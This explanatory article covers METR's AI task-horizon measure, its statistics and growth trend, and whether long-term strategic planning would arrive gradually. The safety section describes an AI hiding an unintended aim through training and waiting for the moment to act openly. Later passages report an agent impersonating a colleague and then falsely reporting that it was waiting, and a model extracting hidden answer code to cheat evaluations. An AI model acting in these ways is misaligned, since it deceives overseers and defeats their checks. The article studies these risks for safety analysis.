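# Growth in AI task horizons and the arrival of long-term strategic planning

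## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

The time horizon, or task horizon, of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the length of the tasks it can finish without help, measured by the time a skilled person would need to do them. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, nearly all in software and related research, and ran AI models released since 2019 on the same set. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over those six years, the time horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months, an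 interval researchers call the doubling time.

The gradual-arrival claim is that growing time horizons show long-term strategic planning arriving gradually and visibly. It extrapolates from the regular growth so far. AI systems have moved from tasks of seconds to tasks of hours in steps that anyone could watch, so perhaps they will reach plans that span months and years in the same way, with clumsy planners appearing well before good ones. The researchers who built the measure have not gone this far. In METR (2026), a note on the limits of the method, one of the original paper's main authors called it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of a time horizon of months or years.

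### Agents, scaffolds and human time

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To let it carry out tasks, developers wrap it in software called a scaffold, which gives it tools (a command line, a file editor, perhaps a web browser), keeps its notes, and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next proposal. A model running inside a scaffold is an agent, meaning that it takes many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Some researchers call the scaffold a "harness", including Chen, Wang and Qu (2026). *The Horizon Gap*, their survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a time horizon describes a model and scaffold together.

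METR measures human time by how long a task takes someone new to the project. Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and the owner hires a freelance programmer who has never seen the code to fix it. If she needs two hours, working as fast as she can, the repair is a 2-hour task, even though the programmer who built the site might have done it in 15 minutes because he would have known where to look. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts its current figures, METR compares the people it times with new hires or freelance contractors.

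A task's measured length depends heavily on whose time is counted. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real repairs from one of their own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 2 hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The gap is probably smaller for METR's test tasks, which are designed to need little background, but an agent that can replace two hours of a newcomer's work may still replace much less of an experienced employee's.

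An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the agent's past successes and failures. METR warns against two misunderstandings of this number.

A time horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not, as people often assume, to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent can also run for a long time without making progress. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server.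 The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes and never copied any code.

The other misunderstanding is that human time can be added up across separate tasks. On METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel without communicating. METR calls work "long" only when its parts depend on one another. Its example is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

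This requirement gives the gradual-arrival claim much of its initial plausibility. If the parts of a task depend on one another, finishing a longer task should require keeping track of earlier steps for longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the results, also describes this as a weakness of agents, which seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

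A long time horizon is different from a long context or long-term memory, though the three are easily confused. A model's context length is the amount of text it can attend to at once, and a system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available in a later one. Chen and colleagues point out that both vary independently of task length. A scaffold that repeatedly summarises earlier work can let a model with a short context complete a long task, while a system with a very long context may retain nothing between sessions. Announcements of longer contexts or better memory are therefore not direct evidence about time horizons, and they are even less direct evidence about strategy.

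### What strategic planning requires

Strategic planning means choosing and revising a course of action towards a distant goal, under uncertainty, with limited resources, delayed feedback and other actors who respond. Comparing two jobs helps distinguish strategic planning from task length. One is porting a large program, which means rewriting it in another programming language so that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. The other is running a company for two years. If a capable person would also need two years for the port, the two jobs take the same human time but make very different demands.

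- Strategy involves choosing subgoals. The port arrives with its goal fixed and much of the route marked out, because every part of the old program needs a counterpart in the new one. The head of a company has to decide what is worth attempting at all: which product, for which customers, and whether to aim for growth or profit this year.
- It involves allocating scarce resources. A porting agent that wastes a day on a bad idea can usually restore yesterday's files and start again. A company that has put its cash into a warehouse cannot also pay it out in wages.
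- The planner has to act on delayed and noisy feedback. Anyone can run the old and new programs on the same input and compare the results within minutes. A price rise in March shows up in the autumn accounts, mixed in with the season, a rival's sale and the departure of the best salesperson.
- It has to anticipate other actors. A programming language does not react to being used well. Competitors cut their prices in response to a price cut, and suppliers drive harder bargains once they notice that a customer depends on them.
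- It has to know when to abandon a plan. If the port is going wrong, failing tests usually show it. A product that has sold badly for nine months may need patience or may need to be dropped, and there is no test to run.

The contrast is one of degree. Porting a program requires early decisions, such as how the new version will manage memory, and a poor choice may cause trouble only months later. But much of the remaining work splits into pieces that separate agents could translate and check in parallel, so a port is partly a case of the thousand one-hour problems. An ideally verifiable task has a result that somebody can check quickly and clearly, for instance by running tests. A port comes close to this ideal, while running a company is very far from it.

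Coherence, a narrower notion than strategy, is the degree to which an agent's actions over a long period fit together and serve the same goal. A manager who consistently pursues a hopeless business plan for two years is coherent but a poor strategist. An agent also needs coherence to carry out a good strategy. Wang and colleagues cite tests with a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in repeated loops. Such lapses can ruin a business before the quality of its strategy affects the outcome.

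### Why the question matters for safety

Some of the failures that safety researchers fear most require a long plan. An AI might, for example, have a hidden aim that its developers did not intend and would remove if they found it. To achieve that aim, it would have to behave well through months of training and testing, judge what its overseers can see, pass up small gains that would expose it, and recognise when acting openly would succeed. Running a company against a competitor makes similar demands. A system that cannot plan this way can still do harm, by deleting a database or helping a criminal, but it cannot sustain a long deception. If the ability arrives gradually, the first systems to have it should be bad at it. They would reveal their aims too early or contradict themselves, and researchers could catch them, work out how the aims arose and try remedies on systems too weak to do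 great damage. If the ability arrives in a single jump, the first system to attempt such a plan might succeed.

Even a gradual arrival of long-term strategic planning helps only if AI systems that are still weak planners attempt such plans, fail and get noticed. A system that understood its own weakness might wait, although judging that weakness correctly already takes some strategic skill.

Time-horizon figures already inform judgements of this kind. METR (2025), a November progress report, describes a plan to regularly assess whether the AI industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems, partly on the basis of capability evaluations and extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a time horizon of one month (167 working hours), partly because they could not rule out that a system with that horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm.

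### Three premises

The gradual-arrival claim rests on three premises, and evidence can count for or against each of them separately:

1. The measured growth is smooth.
2. What evaluators measure tracks strategic planning.
3. The measurement comes early enough, and is public enough, for people to act on it.

All three have to hold. A smooth curve is no help if it tracks some ability other than strategy, or if it is published after the systems are already in use.

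Smoothness describes the trend over years, and single measurements are too imprecise to settle whether it holds. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A new model somewhat above or below the trend line is therefore weak evidence about smoothness. A jump of several doublings between model generations would count against the premise, as would a lasting change in the growth rate.

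Most of the dispute concerns the link between the measure and strategic planning. Kwa and colleagues list what their tasks leave out, and much of it is part of running a company. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it, and code scores every result, which reduces the need for sensible value judgements.

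The two kinds of ability are easy to confuse. To explain why they chose the one-month mark, Kwa and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would surpass humans at writing large software applications and founding startups. Ngo meant an AI with that advantage across tasks in general. A footnote in the paper makes clear that the METR forecast concerns a one-month time horizon on software tasks, so it supports the claim about applications much better than the claim about startups. The January 2026 note raises the same problem for longer periods, asking whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job unsupervised. It concludes that there is no right answer, because none of the tasks includes a back-and-forth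 with a human.

The two abilities may also grow at different speeds. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the difficulty of applying such training where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in running a company is both. The premise would gain support if agents with longer time horizons also did better, by a similar margin, at jobs that involve rivals, tight budgets and late feedback.

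Whether the warning would come in time depends on what METR can measure and when it publishes. Its page covers some but not all public models, and since May 2026 has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. Two years of full-time work is about 4,000 hours, which is 250 times that limit, or about eight doublings. In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their paper, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

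## How is a time horizon calculated, and what does the number assume?

METR's procedure for calculating a time horizon involves judgement at every stage, from choosing the tasks to fitting a curve to the results. Most of these choices change the calculated horizon by less than a factor of two, but the choice of curve can change the predicted success rate on a very long project by a factor of about two million.

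### From tasks to success rates

The 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used came from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven ranged from a minute to 30 hours. One of these, rated at 56 minutes, asks the agent to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The remaining seven were machine learning research problems, rated at eight hours each. The current version of the suite has 228 tasks.

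Some tasks have a graded score, which METR turns into success or failure by setting a threshold at human level. On the eight-hour research problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR times professionals who work in the same environment as the AI agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. It keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. For two attempts, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI models' performance better, because human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a few very slow attempts. According to METR's January 2026 note,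 using the ordinary average would increase the estimated task lengths by about 25%.

Nearly half of the 558 human attempts on the two collections of longer tasks failed, and the calculation excludes those failures. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since somebody who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it profitable to give up early and try another task. They also calculated a time horizon for the people, using the same method as for agents, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to eight hours of work per task. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

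Where METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates one. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) puts 80% of single human timings within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because both measures are so noisy, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. This biases the result in the opposite direction from the missing failures, and the net effect is uncertain.

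METR then runs each agent on every task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. Before these runs, staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks. Afterward, they look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and change the scores where necessary.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of a little over two hours. In repeated runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many tasks require something the agent cannot do, so running it again on them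 will not help.

### The curve and its two horizons

METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results. Let t be a task's human time and p the agent's probability of success. The odds of success are p/(1−p), which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 4 at 80% and 99 at 99%. The formula assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount every time the task doubles in length:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t)

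The logarithm on the left is the natural one. A higher α means more success at every task length, and a higher β means a steeper decline as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. METR estimates margins of error by repeating the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

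At the 50% horizon, t_50, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so α = β·log2(t_50). Putting this back into the formula gives log(p/(1−p)) = β·log2(t_50/t). To find the horizon for another success rate q, write logit(q) for log(q/(1−q)) and solve for t:

t_q = t_50·2^(−logit(q)/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, and a β of 0.6. The value of β is illustrative but realistic, since it makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth. (METR's own papers use natural logarithms for time as well, and on that scale the same steepness is 0.87.)

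- **80% horizon.** The logit of 80% is log 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 8 hours.
- **99% horizon.** The logit of 99% is log 99, or 4.60. Dividing by 0.6 gives 7.66 doublings, a factor of about 200, so the 99% horizon is about 12 minutes.

An agent that completes half of all week-long tasks would therefore have a 99% success rate on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because its data cannot support them. In a January note, METR estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, no agent could reach 99% at any length, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

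The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. Two numbers, α and β, fix the whole curve, so results at one end move the estimate at the other. In its March note, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and the flatter curve crossed 50% later. Failures on long tasks can lower the 50% horizon. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), the blogger shash42 noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it solved none between two and four hours.

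According to METR's March note, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. That month, METR also corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had made all the curves too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Allowing for noise in the human times might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% is plausible. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of two in either direction, which is about seven months of progress on the long-run trend.

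### Two curves and a 1,000-hour project

The choice of curve matters much more for tasks far longer than any in the suite. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler rule for METR's data. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far into the task it is. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

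p = 2^(−t/t_50)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of smaller ones, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord's rule has one adjustable number where METR's has two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close given the noise. For the agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the rule gives an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

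On tasks shorter than 40 hours, the success rates from the two rules never differ by more than about 7 percentage points. But on a project of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work, the odds of success are very different. The project is 25 half-lives long, so on Ord's rule the agent succeeds with probability 2^(−25), or about 3 in 100 million. On the logistic curve, the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling beyond the 50% horizon. The project is 4.64 doublings beyond it, which gives log-odds of −2.79, or a success rate of about 6%. Results on tasks of up to 30 hours, the longest in the suite, could easily fail to show which rule is right.

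Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra number, the shape, that lets the hazard rate change during a task. A shape of 1 gives Ord's original constant rate, and a shape below 1 means the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated a shape below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. So if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

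The table gives the success rates of an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on all three curves.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| 10 hours | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.000003% | 0.8% | 6% |

The Weibull and logistic curves stay within about 4 percentage points of each other up to 160 hours, but differ sevenfold at 1,000 hours. It is hard to tell from existing data which is more accurate. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits slightly better, while Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seemed more plausible to him before he saw the data. METR compared the curves by withholding one family of tasks at a time and predicting an agent's results on that family. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did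 about equally well, and the best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same β for every AI model.

Ord's original rule does better on some other sets of tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted both the constant-rate and logistic curves to results on 50 problems from a website of mathematical puzzles that require programming. The constant-rate curve fitted moderately well, with a median R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the strongest model, it gave a 50% horizon of 4.1 hours, and the logistic curve gave 4.3. Only three or four problems took people longer than that, so the results barely test the range in which the curves diverge. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on generated tasks with varying numbers of steps. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a straight-line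 decline or a sudden threshold for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the paper did not test the logistic curve.

### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

The hazard rate can fall whether or not an agent is getting better at a project. It might fall because an agent that has got through the early part has understood the project, corrected its first mistakes and become less likely to go wrong, which would be encouraging evidence of coherence.

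Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and the agent's half-life on them is 14 hours, while the other half are easy, and its half-life on them is 200 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task. The overall success rate is about 50% at 40 hours and 1.6% at 1,000 hours, where the agent still completes one in 32 easy tasks but almost no hard ones. Because the hard tasks drop out of the successes, anyone who looked only at the overall curve would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it goes on.

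Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. The example agent's ratio is a fifth, so it meets this condition. The same curve is even compatible with a failure rate that rises during every task.

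Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at one task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult task of twice the length. If the rate rises during a task, two successes at the shorter task are more likely than one at the longer. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any of the main analyses. Most of the strongest models showed signs of a rising rate, but in the newer data these signs disappeared when the analysis included only tasks with human timings.

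The test has its own weakness, because it assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a short task. Zhao checked this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each step needs the previous answer. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a chain of 48, it got all 24 right in only 573 of 800. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop was larger in a second model. These are toy problems, not agent tasks, but they show that length can make a task harder from early on. Records of final success or failure are usually not enough to distinguish this effect from an agent becoming less reliable as it works.

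The 6% success rate on 1,000-hour projects is therefore weak evidence about strategic planning, even if the logistic curve is right. Agents could reach that rate because they can follow a coherent plan throughout a long project, or because a minority of long projects happen to be easy for them.

### Do equal multiples mean equal progress?

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

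Their simpler method replaces log2(t) in METR's formula with f(log2(t)), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. The spline cannot decrease, and all 26 models share it, so every model's results help estimate its shape. METR had tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not improve on the logistic curve.

The fuller method uses item-response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the students. Each task's difficulty θ is f evaluated at the task's human time, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. The log-odds of success are α − βθ, where α differs for each AI model and β is the same for all. The method also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If runs were independent and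 the logistic curve were correct, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but in the data 83% are.

Nguyen and Fithian compared both methods with the shared-β logistic curve on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both methods did better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the three methods give nearly identical curves.

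The improvement comes from a nearly flat stretch in f between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally difficult for AI models, although the longest take people 15 times as long as the shortest. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks half the time therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute tasks half the time. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase and looks the same size on METR's chart, but it requires a much larger gain in ability. Horizon growth across the flat stretch is therefore a poor guide to how much ability the same proportional growth will require elsewhere.

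The human times used in this analysis are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. METR acknowledged in its January note that most of the longer tasks lack timings. A consistent error in the experts' estimates could therefore distort the recent part of the trend especially. Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as given and also assumed that the tasks represent real software work.

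They do not dispute the exponential trend. Neither their methods nor METR's use release dates in the fitting, so the formula does not impose the growth. Their estimates of each model's ability, the α values, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly once rescaled (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of rising ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

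The conversion from human time to difficulty matters most to the gradual-arrival claim beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight line to continue there. If difficulty levels off for tasks between one month and two years long, a modest gain in ability from one model to the next could raise the time horizon from one month to two years. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stay near one month for a long time while models continued to improve.

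## How steady has the growth been, and how well has it been forecast?

OpenAI's GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about 2 seconds. By November 2026 the best public models could do tasks that take people a working week, or about 40 hours. That is 72,000 times as long, or roughly 16 doublings in under eight years. METR has changed its task suite twice in that time, so the table lists the version used for each figure.

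| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original (1.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | Original (1.0) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | Original (1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (95% interval 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | Original (1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (95% interval 5.3 to 66 h) | 1.1 |
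| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | November 2026 update |

METR made the first change because most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less and models were increasingly able to complete them, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Version 1.1 added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added even longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, citing the news outlet The Information. That figure is less certain than the older ones because most of the human times in the newest suite are estimates.

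Within the original suite, the record moved in small steps. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures for three models that appeared between April and August 2025: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Each is 20 to 25% above the one before, which is well inside the margin of error of any single measurement. (METR's figures for one model also differ between publications. The paper by Kwa and colleagues gives o3 about 110 minutes.)

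Jumps in AI task horizons had seemed possible in 2025, because AI companies were greatly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and several had finished training runs much larger than the one behind GPT-4. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that none of this had produced a very large jump.

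The biggest step in the table between consecutive releases by one company is from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon grew by a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings, in about two and a half months. But the two figures come from different versions of the suite, and their intervals overlap heavily. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, explains the wide interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Only 19 tasks were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably, so its horizon depended on its results on a handful of tasks, many of which had no measured human time.

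### A gap in the middle of 2026

The record is hardest to interpret between February and November 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current figures, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated. The horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts them as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them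 as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

The lowest figure would mean that horizons had not grown in the four months since Opus 4.6, and the highest would mean that they had doubled more than four times. Steady growth, with a doubling every 3.6 months, would have given about 26 hours. Both published intervals include that figure, but they also include many others.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly from the long-term trend. That was a sensible way to judge one model's risk, but because the conclusion relied partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend is smooth. A similar problem affects Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which METR (2026) tested the same month on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public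 model had solved before, and the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability. METR described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", but they were also consistent with a larger one, although Anthropic supplied a little further evidence that the advance was on-trend.

The horizons measured at either end of this gap are compatible with steady growth, but also with a jump of two doublings before or after a pause.

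### From seven months to under four

A rough calculation from the table shows that the doubling time has shortened. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled 10.8 times in six years, or once every 6.7 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the working-week horizon of November 2026, it doubled 5.3 times in 21 months, or once every 3.9 months.

Evidence that growth had sped up accumulated gradually. In its original announcement, METR said that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it based that estimate on only six models. By August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Version 1.1 of the suite strengthened the evidence in early 2026. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, highlighted that time horizons had grown tenfold a year since 2024, compared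 with 3.3-fold a year at the earlier seven-month doubling time.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months across the old and new tasks together, which is the same tenfold yearly growth. The 95% interval is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which corresponds to a wide range of yearly growth, from about 50 times down to 5.5 times. Even the slow end is much faster than a doubling every seven months. Some press coverage of the update, including Newsroom America's summary, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months. That figure matches the faster recent stretch, not the seven-month average for 2019–2025 for which the chart became known.

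Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the measure itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons should grow quickly through that range even if ability improves at a constant rate. This may have exaggerated the speed-up around 2024. It cannot explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was all above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more regularly.

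Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could also affect the results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. An error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

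If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests one that can't be checked with the public data: METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. In that case, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR estimates, and true growth would be faster than estimated.

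Errors in estimated task lengths, which the November suite relies on heavily, could instead make growth look faster than it was. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours in 15 months takes 4.1 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If the tasks rated at 40 hours really take people 20, there were only 3.1 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. That would still be clearly faster than growth before 2024.

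So the acceleration is probably real, which makes the trend harder to describe as a single exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date), but that comparison used models released up to March 2025. On a logarithmic chart, where constant exponential growth is a straight line, the record to late 2026 looks more like two straight stretches with a bend around 2024.

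The rate may have changed before, and there is some evidence that it is changing now. A separate METR report from November 2026, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. The comparison covers only one company and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It does not translate directly into time horizons, but if horizons sped up in proportion, from doubling every four months to doubling every two, they would be growing at about the fast end of METR's November interval.

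### How four forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues made the longest-range forecast, for a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their trend implied that AI would reach it between 2027 and 2031, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of the work. With a constant seven-month doubling time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would grow to 167 hours by the middle of 2029. Kinniment and colleagues' self-described naive extrapolation of the newer trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027, so it would pass 167 hours about a month earlier. That would be in the first year of the published range and two years sooner than the seven-month trend implies.

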